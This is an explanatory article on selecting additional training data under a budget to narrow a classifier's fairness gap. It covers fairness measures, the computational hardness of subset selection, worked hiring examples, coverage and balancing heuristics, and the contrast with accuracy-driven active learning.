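# Selecting additional training data under a budget to improve a classifier's fairness

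## The selection problem and its terms

Selecting training data for fairness means choosing which new examples to add to a classifier's training data so that the classifier treats two groups of people more equally. The candidate examples are called the pool, and the budget covers only part of it. *Data Acquisition for Improving Model Fairness Using Reinforcement Learning* (Hasan and Pradhan, 2024) illustrates the task with an invented hiring firm. The firm's résumé-screening program favours men over women by 35 percentage points, and its data scientist has a budget that allows the training data to grow by a fifth.

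A binary classifier is a program that takes a description of a case, such as an applicant's degree and years of experience, and makes one of two predictions, here favourable or unfavourable. A training procedure adjusts the program's numerical settings until its predictions match the recorded outcomes, or labels, of past cases (the training data) as closely as possible. Performance on the training data therefore overstates performance on new cases, so practitioners hold back two other sets of cases. They use validation data to guide choices during development, including which examples to acquire, and test data only for the final measurement.

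Each example also belongs to a group, defined by an attribute such as sex or race. The protected group is the one the classifier may be disadvantaging. A group's base rate is the share of its examples whose recorded label is favourable. In Adult, a census dataset that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the base rate for women is 11 percent.

### Four measures of the gap

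Suppose a classifier screens 100 women and 100 men, and the firm later records who was in fact suitable for the job.

| Group | Recorded label | Predicted favourable | Predicted unfavourable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Suitable | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Women | Unsuitable | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Men | Suitable | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Men | Unsuitable | 8 | 32 | 40 |

Each row is a group-label cell, the set of examples that share one group and one label. The base rates are 0.40 for women and 0.60 for men. In the formulas below, S = 0 denotes the protected group (women) and S = 1 the other group (men). Y = 1 denotes a favourable label and Ŷ = 1 a favourable prediction, so P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) is the share of women who receive a favourable prediction.

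Demographic parity requires that share to be the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

The demographic parity gap is the protected group's rate of favourable predictions minus the other group's rate. Here 30 of 100 women and 56 of 100 men receive a favourable prediction, so the gap is 0.30 − 0.56 = −0.26. The minus sign means that women, the protected group, receive favourable predictions less often.

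Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two conditions that take the recorded label into account. Equal opportunity compares only the people who deserved the favourable prediction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1)

The classifier accepts 24 of the 40 suitable women and 48 of the 60 suitable men, which gives an equal opportunity gap of 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. Equalized odds is stricter. It requires equal true positive rates, as above, and also equal false positive rates:

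P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 1)

The false positive rates are 6/60 = 0.10 for women and 8/40 = 0.20 for men, so the classifier fails on both counts.

A fourth condition, which Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FALCON*, list under the name equalized error rate, ignores the direction of the mistakes:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | S = 0) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | S = 1)

The classifier rejects 40 percent of suitable women but only 20 percent of suitable men. An auditor who looked only at error rates would find almost nothing wrong, because the classifier makes 22 mistakes among the women and 20 among the men, a difference in error rates of only 0.02.

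The measures can also conflict. A perfect classifier, with every prediction equal to the recorded label, would bring the last three gaps to zero but leave a demographic parity gap of −0.20, the difference in base rates. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity. They also object that a classifier can satisfy it unfairly. If the firm accepted the 60 suitable men and picked 60 women by lot, demographic parity would hold, but on average only 24 of the 40 suitable women would be accepted, giving an equal opportunity gap of −0.40. They add that this pattern can arise naturally when there is little or no training data for one group, which is the situation in which people look for more data.

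All four measures can be computed from the eight counts in the table. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious because they don't depend on what the individual features mean or how the classifier uses them. Hardt and colleagues also prove that no oblivious measure can distinguish between certain situations that people might judge very differently. Three of the four measures also rely on the recorded label being correct.

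### The formal problem

Let D be the existing training data, P the pool, B the budget and F the chosen fairness gap. F(D) is shorthand for a whole procedure: train a classifier on D, let it make predictions on held-out data, and compute the gap from the resulting table. In the version that Hasan and Pradhan set out, the task is to find an acquired set A such that

A ⊆ P,  |A| ≤ B,  and  |F(D ∪ A)| < |F(D)|

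The bars around A denote its number of members, and the bars around F denote the absolute value of the gap. Moving from −0.26 to +0.10 is therefore an improvement, while moving from −0.26 to +0.30 is overshoot, which leaves a wider gap in the other direction.

As written, the inequality is a weak requirement. If one more woman in the table received a favourable prediction, the gap would go from −0.26 to −0.25 and A would qualify. Hasan and Pradhan ask for a "substantially fairer" model, but the formula sets no minimum improvement. Retraining the model once is enough to verify that a proposed set improves fairness, but nobody can guarantee in advance that the pool contains such a set.

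Finding the best set is a different and much larger task:

A* = the A ⊆ P with |A| ≤ B that makes |F(D ∪ A)| smallest

Tae and colleagues state their problem in this form, with fairness as a score to maximise (one minus the largest disparity between any two groups). They apply it round by round, with a limit b on each round and a total budget B, so solving every round exactly does not guarantee the best use of the whole budget. Their objective measures F on the validation set, whereas Hasan and Pradhan define F on the test data and give their algorithm the test set as an input, so the final score is no longer independent of the selection.

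### The cost of exhaustive search

The only general way to be certain of finding A* is to try every set within the budget, retraining the classifier once for each. With a pool of 100 examples and a budget of five, there are 79,375,495 non-empty sets to try. At one second per retraining, the search would take about two and a half years. With a budget of ten, it would take more than 600,000 years.

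Hasan and Pradhan give the general running time of an exhaustive search as O(N^B × Tr), where N is the size of the pool, B is the number of examples the budget allows, and Tr is the time one retraining takes. Such a search would be infeasible in their own experiments. They divided the 45,222 records of Adult into training data, test data and pool in the ratio 1 : 4 : 15, which leaves about 33,900 candidates, and set the budget at 20 percent of the pool, or about 6,800 examples. The number of possible sets of that size has more than 7,300 digits.

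Testing each candidate on its own takes far less computation. It requires N retrainings, which take a little over nine hours for the Adult pool at one second each, and the buyer then keeps the B candidates with the best individual results. However, individual results do not determine how a set will perform. Suppose the gap is −0.05 and each of two batches would raise it by 0.06. Either batch alone brings the gap to +0.01. If their effects simply add, buying both brings it to +0.07, which is farther from zero than the original gap.

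Hasan and Pradhan describe subset selection in general as NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but there are far too many groups to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether every problem in NP has a fast method is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

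Data selection can be NP-hard for two separate reasons, and *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026), a work on choosing training data for language models, gives a short proof for each. The first is that examples may have different prices. Even if their values simply add up, the buyer then faces the knapsack problem of packing the most value under a spending limit. The second is that examples may partly duplicate one another, which makes the problem NP-hard even without a spending limit. If prices are equal and values add up, the buyer can just sort the candidates by value and take the top B. Hasan and Pradhan assume equal prices, so in their setting the difficulty has to come from how examples combine. A fairness gap adds another difficulty because the goal is to bring it to zero rather than to maximize a value. Even if each example's effect on the gap added perfectly, choosing effects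 that exactly cancel the gap would be a version of Subset Sum, the NP-hard problem of picking numbers that add up to a given total.

A recent result has not changed this. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a central NP problem, needs exponential time. But Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general and gives nothing new for Subset Sum.

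NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all possible inputs, so it does not show that selecting from a particular pool is difficult, or that it is hard to find a set that improves fairness without being the best possible. The difficulty can lie in choosing the subset even when training is quick. *Training Data Subset Selection for Regression with Controlled Generalization Error* (Sivasubramanian, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) shows this for a related problem, predicting numbers instead of classes, where fitting the model to a given subset can be quick but choosing the subset is NP-hard. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (Roh, Whang and colleagues, 2021) treats the selection of clean examples, under a cap for each group-label cell, as a knapsack problem with several limits. It notes that such problems are strongly NP-hard and uses a greedy method, which sorts the examples and accepts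 each one that breaks no limit. A special case can still be easier than the general problem. With the model held fixed and only four cells, one could try every split of the selection among the cells and take the best-scoring examples in each, which is slow but does not take exponential time.

Even with unlimited computing, selection would face a statistical obstacle, because a gap measured on held-out data is only an estimate. Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, prove a limit of this kind for accuracy when the buyer keeps m of n existing examples. They construct classification problems in which a good subset always exists, but no selection method can reliably identify it unless the validation set is far larger than the training set. The remaining error is at least a constant times n/(n + v), where v is the size of the validation set. When the selector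 keeps a fifth of the data, the constant is only about 0.000013, so the theorem shows that the error does not vanish but gives little indication of its size in practice. The theorem does not cover fairness gaps, though a selector must also estimate the gap between two groups from limited data.

### What the buyer sees, and what the budget counts

The formal statement doesn't specify how much the buyer knows before paying. Three settings recur in research and practice, and B means something different in each.

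| Setting | Known before paying | What B counts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels visible before purchase | Features, group and label of every candidate | Examples kept |
| Labels paid for one by one | Features and group, but not the label | Labels requested |
| Whole datasets bought unseen | Source, size, perhaps the mix of groups | Money |

Hasan and Pradhan work in the first setting. Their method, DataSift, retrains the classifier on a trial batch before deciding whether to keep it, and counts only the batches it keeps against the budget. This suits organisations that already hold the pool or buy from a seller who allows trials, but few others.

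In the second setting, the buyer has many unlabelled cases and pays someone to label a few, a procedure called active learning. Tae and colleagues count every requested label toward the budget, including those that their system, Falcon, sets aside because they turn out to be the wrong kind for closing the gap. *Fairness Without Harm* (2024) likewise fixes the number of labels per round and varies the number of rounds.

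In the third setting, the buyer cannot see individual examples. The closest formal treatments are of buying by group. In *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (2022), a model builder has a fixed budget B and pays c_k for each example from group k, so the numbers bought, n_k, must satisfy c₁n₁ + … + c_K n_K ≤ B. The running example is a set of labelled satellite images for detecting deforestation, with prices that vary by country. If one country's images cost $1 each and another's cost $4, then $1,000 buys 1,000 of the first or 250 of the second, and buying equal numbers from both means spending four times as much on the second. *Slice Tuner* (2020) also divides a total budget among parts of the data, called slices, before anyone has seen the new examples. A buyer of a whole dataset has even less control and must take whatever mix of groups and labels it contains.

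Depending on the setting, a budget of 1,000 may therefore mean 1,000 examples kept after a search through many more, or 1,000 labels of which the classifier uses only some.

### Acquisition and other remedies

Acquiring data is one of several ways to narrow a gap. *FairSelect* (2026) uses the standard division of these methods into changes to the training data, the training procedure and the finished predictions. Hasan and Pradhan place acquisition in the first category, but most methods there rework examples that the owner already has. For example, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, learn a weight for each existing example, and *Trusting Fair Data* (2024) deals with removing examples that contribute to discrimination. Giving five women's records ten times the weight still leaves the classifier with information about only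 five women. Methods that constrain training add a fairness condition or penalty, but no new evidence. Adjusting predictions afterwards takes the least work, since Hardt and colleagues do it without retraining, but it requires knowing each person's group at the moment of decision and can use only the classifier's existing output. In the table above, the firm could close the equal opportunity gap by accepting half of the rejected women by lot, which would on average admit 8 more suitable women and 27 more unsuitable ones. Well-chosen new examples might instead teach the classifier to distinguish suitable women from unsuitable ones.

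## Why most affordable selections do not improve fairness

A budget may allow an enormous number of selections, very few of which improve the classifier's fairness. A pool small enough to check by hand shows how this happens.

Suppose an employer sorts applicants into four categories by group (A or B, where B is the protected group) and qualification (high or low). For each category, the classifier predicts the label that is more common in the training data, and it predicts rejection if there is a tie.

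| Category | Positive labels | Negative labels | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-high | 30 | 10 | Accept |
| A-low | 10 | 30 | Reject |
| B-high | 4 | 6 | Reject |
| B-low | 2 | 18 | Reject |

Half of the applicants in each group are highly qualified, so the classifier accepts 50 percent of group A and nobody from group B. The demographic parity gap is −0.50.

The pool holds 20 candidates: 4 positive and 6 negative B-high examples, and 10 from the other three categories. A budget of three examples allows 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 non-empty sets. Three examples can change only the B-high prediction, since changing any other would take at least 17. To change it, positives must outnumber negatives in B-high, which requires adding three positives and no negatives. The pool's four B-high positives can form four such sets. The other 1,346 sets leave the gap unchanged.

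Testing the candidates one at a time would reveal nothing, because no single example changes a prediction, and neither does any pair. Buying equal numbers from each group also fails. If the employer buys four examples, two from each group, B-high can reach at best six positives against six negatives, and a tie means rejection. A bigger budget helps little if the employer spends it at random. The chance that a random draw closes the gap peaks at 1.6 percent, with seven examples, and is zero with 16 or more. Buying the whole pool would leave B-high with 8 positives against 12 negatives, because the pool repeats the 40:60 split that caused the original rejection.

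The example exaggerates how rarely a purchase changes the gap, because a majority rule changes in jumps. A model such as logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, shifts slightly with every new training example. With such a model, many purchases would move the gap a little, some of them in the wrong direction, but few would move it far.

Whether the three positives count as an improvement also depends on the measure. We assume that each category has the same share of positive labels among the test applicants as in the training data. The differences below are B's rate minus A's.

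| Measure | Before | After three B-high positives |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Equal opportunity gap | −0.75 | +0.05 |
| Difference in false positive rates | −0.25 | +0.15 |
| Difference in error rates | 0.00 | +0.10 |

An employer who cared about equal error rates had no gap to begin with, and the purchase would create one.

### Which group-label cells help

Tae and colleagues work out which examples to look for by splitting each fairness measure into the classifier's accuracy on separate group-label cells. For demographic parity, write p for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate, and TNR for the share of its negative cases that the classifier rejects. Then for each group

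P(Ŷ = 1) = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

In the résumé-screening table of the previous section, the women's rate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30 and the men's is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Better accuracy on suitable women raises the women's rate, and better accuracy on unsuitable men lowers the men's. If more examples from a cell improve accuracy on that cell, the examples to acquire are therefore positive examples of women and negative examples of men.

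Even if the classifier accepted every suitable woman and rejected every unsuitable man, with its other rates unchanged, women's acceptance rate would be 0.46 and men's 0.48. Closing the remaining gap would require new mistakes, such as accepting more unsuitable women.

The same reasoning gives a target for each of the other measures. The first three rows below assume that the protected group has the lower rates. Predictive parity, which was not among the earlier measures, requires favourable predictions to be correct equally often in both groups, and the same for unfavourable predictions.

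| Measure | Examples to acquire |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Protected group's positives, or the other group's negatives |
| Equal opportunity | Protected group's positives |
| Equalized odds | Protected group's positives if true positive rates differ more; otherwise the other group's negatives |
| Predictive parity | Both labels, from the group whose predictions are less reliable, looking at the kind of prediction (favourable or unfavourable) with the larger gap |
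| Equalized error rate | Both labels, from the group with the higher error rate |

Half of the protected group's possible examples therefore make demographic parity worse. Suppose new negative examples teach the screening program to reject 95 percent of unsuitable women instead of 90 percent. The program becomes more accurate about women, but their rate of favourable predictions falls from 0.30 to 0.27 and the gap widens from −0.26 to −0.29. The effect is larger in the 20-example pool. After the employer buys the three positives, B-high has 7 positives and 6 negatives. One more negative makes the counts equal, which restores the original gap of −0.50.

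Adding negative examples can still affect equal opportunity indirectly, even though its formula contains no negative cases. Tae and colleagues point out that a model that sees many more negatives from one group may lean towards rejecting that group's members in general, including the suitable ones. This is only a tendency, because negative examples could also help a classifier tell suitable and unsuitable women apart, in which case it might accept more of the suitable ones.

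The share of a pool that lies in the target cells varies. In TravelTime, one of the datasets Tae and colleagues use, the task is to predict whether a person's commute takes longer than 20 minutes. The target cells contain 3,630 women with positive labels and 8,820 men with negative labels, together about a quarter of the 48,940 candidates. For equal opportunity, only the women with positive labels are targets, and they make up 7 percent of the pool. When the researchers bought labels for the 4,000 cases the model was least sure of and trained on all of them, the absolute demographic parity gap grew from 0.79 to 0.86. When they left out the roughly 2,900 cases with unwanted labels, it shrank to 0.11. On a second dataset, Employ, training on all the purchased labels narrowed the gap slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73, so untargeted buying does not always widen the gap.

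The researchers had deliberately skewed the datasets behind these figures, because in the original versions a fairly small number of labels was enough to produce a nearly fair classifier. The share of selections that improve fairness therefore varies from pool to pool.

The target group can also change as data is added. Under equalized odds, the employer in the worked example first looks for B's positives. Once those are in the training data, the largest remaining difference is in false positive rates, 0.40 for B against 0.25 for A, so the target becomes B's negatives. Adding a single B-high negative would then undo all the earlier improvement. Tae and colleagues choose the target again in every round for this reason, but with a classifier that changes this abruptly, even that would only alternate between two bad results.

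Examples in the same target cell are also not equally useful. A positive B-low example belongs to the same group-label cell as a positive B-high one, but adding three of them would give B-low only 5 positives against 18 negatives. Adding seventeen would give it a majority of positives, 19 to 18, but the classifier would then close the demographic parity gap by accepting the less qualified half of B and rejecting the more qualified half.

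### Tests of balance and coverage

A simpler idea is to give each group the same number of examples, which Hasan and Pradhan try on their invented hiring firm. When the firm adds 20 percent more data, split equally between men and women, the disparity falls from 35 to 22 percent. In a second version, the firm first rebuilds its training data with equal numbers of men and women, and a further balanced purchase then lowers the disparity from 27 to 15 percent. In both versions, examples picked at random do at least as well.

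The disparity fell by 12 or 13 points each time, so random buying also worked here, and the balanced starting data gave a disparity 8 points lower before any purchase. The illustration undermines only the belief that splitting a purchase equally has a benefit beyond that of the extra data.

Filling coverage gaps is a more refined version of the same idea. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) defines a pattern as a combination of attribute values, such as Hispanic and widowed, and calls it uncovered if fewer than a chosen number of records match it. Its DeepDiver algorithm searches for the broadest uncovered patterns, and a companion algorithm picks the combinations that would fill the most gaps with the fewest new records. With a threshold of 10, the paper reports 65 such patterns in COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records published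 by the news organisation ProPublica. Only two people matched the widowed Hispanic pattern, and both had reoffended. Coverage does not depend on the label, so a purchase can fill a gap with examples from either the helpful or the harmful cell.

Ekta and Pradhan (2024), in *Valuation-based Data Acquisition for Machine Learning Fairness*, tested whether filling these gaps narrows the demographic parity gap of a logistic regression model. They used COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, Adult with sex, and German Credit (1,000 people's credit records) with age. For each dataset, they set a threshold at which DeepDiver reported one uncovered pattern, then kept adding examples that matched the pattern. The third column below is the threshold minus the number of examples they list as missing.

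| Dataset | Threshold | Examples already matching | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 50 | 37 | Narrowed |
| COMPAS | 200 | 190 | Widened |
| Adult | 10,000 | 9,197 | Widened |

Higher thresholds did not help. Filling every gap took 1,605 new examples at a threshold of 1,000 on COMPAS and 10,803 at a threshold of 20,000 on Adult, and both additions left the model less fair than before. When Ekta and Pradhan instead ranked examples by their estimated effect on the fairness gap, adding 5 percent more data moved that gap from −18 to −4 points on Adult. The top-ranked examples on COMPAS were members of the protected group with favourable outcomes, as the decomposition predicts.

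Ekta and Pradhan conclude that lack of coverage is a poor proxy for unfairness. That is reasonable for the thresholds they used, but those are far above what coverage was meant for. Asudeh and colleagues suggest a minimum of around 30 records per pattern. A pattern with 9,197 records isn't short of examples, and filling the gap helped only in the dataset where the pattern had a few dozen. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit the view that improving coverage helps when examples are scarce.

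Other work has tested balance by changing the mix of existing data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cut the disadvantaged group's share of the training data in steps until none of its members were left. The equal opportunity gap stayed roughly constant on every dataset, and on two of them it shrank slightly when the group was removed entirely. The effect was larger on the NIH dataset, where the group made up nearly half of the training data, so removing it also removed much of the data overall. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026), which compares training strategies on employment data divided by US state and year, likewise finds that sampling groups equally does not necessarily give fairer results than sampling everyone uniformly.

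One reason is that equalizing group sizes does not change the link between group and label. If the employer doubled B's examples at their existing label shares, B-high would go from 4:6 to 8:12, which is the same ratio. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) study a stronger remedy in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. This remedy, joint balancing, gives both groups the same mix of labels. They trained a model to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, using images with a coloured strip that usually matched the answer. Joint balancing cut the equalized odds difference between the two colours from 0.54 to 0.02. But when colour and label together determined the strip's appearance, the balanced model still had a difference of 0.55, and its accuracy was zero on its worst combination of colour and label. Balancing all four combinations of group and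 label is therefore a better default than balancing groups, but it can also fail completely.

### When too few examples cause the gap

The case for increasing a group's representation is strongest when the group's results are poor because the classifier has seen too few examples of it. The B-high category had only ten training examples. Suppose that 60 percent of all B-high applicants are suitable. A random sample of ten would contain five or fewer positives 37 percent of the time, and the classifier would then reject the whole category by chance. With a sample of 100, the risk falls to about 3 percent. The remedy in this case is more B-high examples, whatever their labels. But if only 40 percent are suitable, a larger sample makes rejection more likely. The employer cannot tell from its ten examples which case applies.

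Asudeh and colleagues found what looks like a real shortage of Hispanic women in COMPAS. The data contained only 100, and the researchers set aside 20 for testing. A decision tree trained without any Hispanic women predicted reoffending correctly for fewer than half of those 20, compared with 76 percent of people overall. As the researchers added up to 80 Hispanic women to the training data, accuracy for the test group rose, though the improvement slowed at around 40. Overall accuracy did not change. Each person in a test group of 20 accounts for five percentage points, so the exact shape of the curve means little. A similar test suggests that some groups depend more than others on being represented in the training data. When their own group was left out of training, predictions were correct for 59 percent of men of other races but only 39 percent of women of other races.

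Larger experiments also suggest that each group needs a minimum share of the data. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) held training set size fixed on five datasets and varied each group's share. For photographs of animals and vehicles, overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10 percent or more than 80 percent of the data. For skin images, error rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20 percent. Between such extremes, overall error changed little, although each group's error could vary considerably. The best split differed between datasets and was not always equal, so some methods estimate a separate learning curve for each group before deciding what to buy.

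Balancing the training data demographically can still improve fairness without adding more data. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated videos of people talking, trained on either a demographically balanced set or one in which 65 percent of the people were male and only 11 percent were Black. Each set had 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos, and the two sets matched in the number of people shown and in the software that made the fakes. The detectors trained on balanced data were more accurate and had smaller disparities.

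How differently a model represents the two groups may separate these cases from the failures. In the worked example the groups share nothing, so adding examples from A does not affect accuracy on B. Most classifiers fit one set of parameters to everyone, and *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) notes that data from either group can then benefit both. To test when a group needs its own examples, Alloula, Jones and colleagues, in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), varied a group's share of the training data from zero to 100 percent while keeping the total fixed. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same with or without them in the data. On skin images, accuracy for one source of pictures was almost 10 percent lower if the model had seen none from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the original data nor the model's initial performance on it reliably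 predicted which groups would benefit.

Changing the mix of groups in the training data tends to have little effect when the model represents the groups similarly. Before its final step, a neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, its internal representation. For each label, Alloula and colleagues measured how far apart the two groups' representations were on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They prove that if this distance is at most ε and the representation stays fixed, changing the mix of groups can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With a distance of 0.02 and unchanged overall accuracy, rebalancing could raise a group's accuracy by at most four percentage points. In two large radiology models, balancing by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by X-ray angle or procedure, where the representations were farther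 apart, added about three points.

A buyer could make this measurement before buying any data. But it concerns accuracy within each group, and two groups with identical representations for each label can still have a large demographic parity gap if their base rates differ. The experiments also reallocated a fixed number of examples instead of adding new ones.

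## How the goal differs from collecting data for accuracy

Most methods for choosing which examples to label aim at accuracy, the share of predictions that match the recorded labels. With two groups, accuracy is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = w₀ × A₀ + w₁ × A₁

Here A₀ and A₁ are the classifier's accuracy on the protected group and on the other group, and w₀ and w₁ are the groups' shares of the population. If women make up 10 percent of applicants, one more point of accuracy on men raises overall accuracy by 0.9 points, while one more point on women raises it by 0.1. A buyer who cares only about overall accuracy will spend the budget on men unless a point of accuracy on men costs nine times as much as a point on women. The difference A₀ − A₁ is not weighted by group size, so a one-point gain on women raises it by a full point and the same gain on men lowers it by a full point.

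The two goals can diverge even when the groups are the same size, because a fairness gap depends on which mistakes the classifier stops making. The résumé-screening program described earlier is right about 158 of 200 applicants. If new training data corrects six of its mistakes and causes no new ones, the program will be right about 164 applicants whichever six it corrects, but the fairness gap can shrink or grow depending on which applicants those are.

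| Correction | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| Accepts six more suitable women | 82% | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Rejects six more unsuitable women | 82% | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Accepts six more suitable men | 82% | −0.32 | −0.30 |
| Rejects six more unsuitable men | 82% | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The corrections all have the same effect on accuracy, but two of them narrow the demographic parity gap and two widen it.

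### Uncertainty sampling

The standard accuracy-driven method is uncertainty sampling, which requests labels for the cases the current classifier is least sure about. A label that the classifier can already predict adds little. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the classifier gives a case probability p of having a favourable label, its entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

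For p = 0.6, the entropy is 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. For p = 0.95, it is only 0.286 bits.

The formula depends only on p, so a man and a woman who both have p = 0.6 get the same score, although their labels would affect the demographic parity gap differently. The score also does not indicate which label will come back. If the probability is correct, the woman has a 60 percent chance of adding a positive example, which narrows the gap, and a 40 percent chance of adding a negative one, which widens it.

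Entropy also fails to distinguish a case the classifier has not yet learned about from one that is inherently unpredictable. A method called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021), in *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, tested for its effect on fairness, separates the two by comparing several versions of the classifier:

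BALD score = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

If two versions both give p = 0.5, the score is 1 − 1 = 0 because their predictions are the same. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each version's own entropy is 0.469, so the score is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. A label would then help to show which version is right. BALD has no term for group membership either.

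### Where a group's extra errors come from

Whether data collected for accuracy also narrows the error gap between groups depends on why one group has more errors. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's average error into three parts. They imagine training the same kind of classifier on many random training sets of equal size, and call the majority vote of these classifiers the main prediction.

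| Part | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (N) | Even the best possible prediction from the available features is sometimes wrong | New features |
| Bias (B) | The main prediction differs from the best possible one | A more flexible model |
| Variance (V) | A particular training set leads the classifier away from the main prediction | More examples |

The gap between the groups is then

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

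This holds for differences in error rates, false positive rates and false negative rates. For these, the three terms are weighted averages, because when the main prediction is wrong, a classifier whose prediction differs from it is right.

The employer's B-high category from the previous section illustrates noise and variance. If 60 percent of these applicants are suitable, the best prediction is to accept them all, which is wrong for 40 percent. With a sample of ten, there is a 37 percent chance that the classifier will instead reject them all, which is wrong for 60 percent. The expected error is therefore 0.63 × 0.40 + 0.37 × 0.60 = 0.47. With 100 examples it falls to about 0.41, but no number of examples will bring it below 0.40. Lowering it further would require a new feature, such as a work test result.

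Adding examples or features will not remove bias if the model is too inflexible to fit the patterns in the data. If suitability rises steadily with experience among men but peaks at ten years among women, a model that can only fit a rising line will misclassify many women, however many the training data includes.

Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between the groups, a classifier without new information can have an expected gap of zero only by taking on extra bias or variance, which means making avoidable mistakes. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) likewise trace the conflict between accuracy and equal opportunity to features that separate suitable from unsuitable people less well in one group.

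Suppose half the men and half the women who apply are suitable, and the program gives every applicant a score. Suitable men average 4, suitable women average 3, and unsuitable applicants of either sex average 1, with scores normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate cut-offs lie halfway between each group's two averages and wrongly reject 6.7 percent of suitable men and 15.9 percent of suitable women. Lowering the women's cut-off until both rates are 6.7 percent raises the women's overall error from 15.9 to 18.8 percent. Raising the men's cut-off until both rates are 15.9 percent raises the men's overall error from 6.7 to 9.1 percent. These figures assume unlimited data, so adding more applicants to the training data would not change them. A new feature would help if it added information about which women are suitable.

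Real datasets contain a mixture of these causes. On the Adult dataset, Chen and colleagues found that the gap in false negative rates fell by 40 percent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. With all their training data, women's false negative rate was about 0.06 higher than men's, and men's false positive rate was about 0.08 higher than women's. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that unlimited data of the same kind would reduce the first gap to about 0.04 but leave the second at about 0.08.

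They also found that, among high earners in managerial jobs, the classifier missed 41 percent of women but only 16 percent of men. They suggest that adding a feature with finer job categories might help. In predicting book ratings from reviews, the mean squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors. In this case, by contrast, their analysis suggested that more data on the less represented gender might close the gap completely.

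### Where the goals agree and where they conflict

The goals agree in cases like the book reviews, where more examples of the under-represented group should both improve accuracy and narrow the gap.

Demographic parity is different, because even a perfect classifier violates it when base rates differ. The résumé-screening example has 40 suitable women and 60 suitable men. Giving both groups the same rate of favourable predictions requires at least 20 mistakes, such as accepting 20 unsuitable women, so accuracy cannot exceed 90 percent if parity holds. The program's accuracy is 79 percent, so better data could still improve both accuracy and parity.

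*Fairness Without Harm* makes a similar but more general argument using the Pareto frontier, which is the set of classifiers that, for given training data, cannot be made fairer without becoming less accurate. Fairness methods that work with fixed data can at best reach this frontier and move along it, whereas new data can shift it towards lower error and a smaller fairness gap.

The theoretical support for this is a pair of upper bounds. The first, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

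average loss on the population ≤ G × shift + √(ln(4/δ) / 2n) + average loss on the training data

Loss is a numerical penalty for bad predictions, G is a cap on it, and n is the number of training examples. Shift is the sum of the differences between each kind of case's share of the training data and its share of the population. The second bound limits how far one group's average loss can exceed the population's. It also contains shift, plus a sampling term for the group's own examples and a term that grows with the square of the difference in make-up between the group's data and the whole training set.

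With δ = 0.05, increasing the number of women from 100 to 400 reduces their sampling term from 0.148 to 0.074. Reducing one of the other two terms can increase the other. Suppose cases differ only by sex, and women are 10 percent of both the population and the training data. Shift is zero, and the difference between the women's data and the whole training set is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. If the buyer raises women's share of the training data to half, that difference falls to 1.0 and its square falls from 3.24 to 1.00, but shift rises to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

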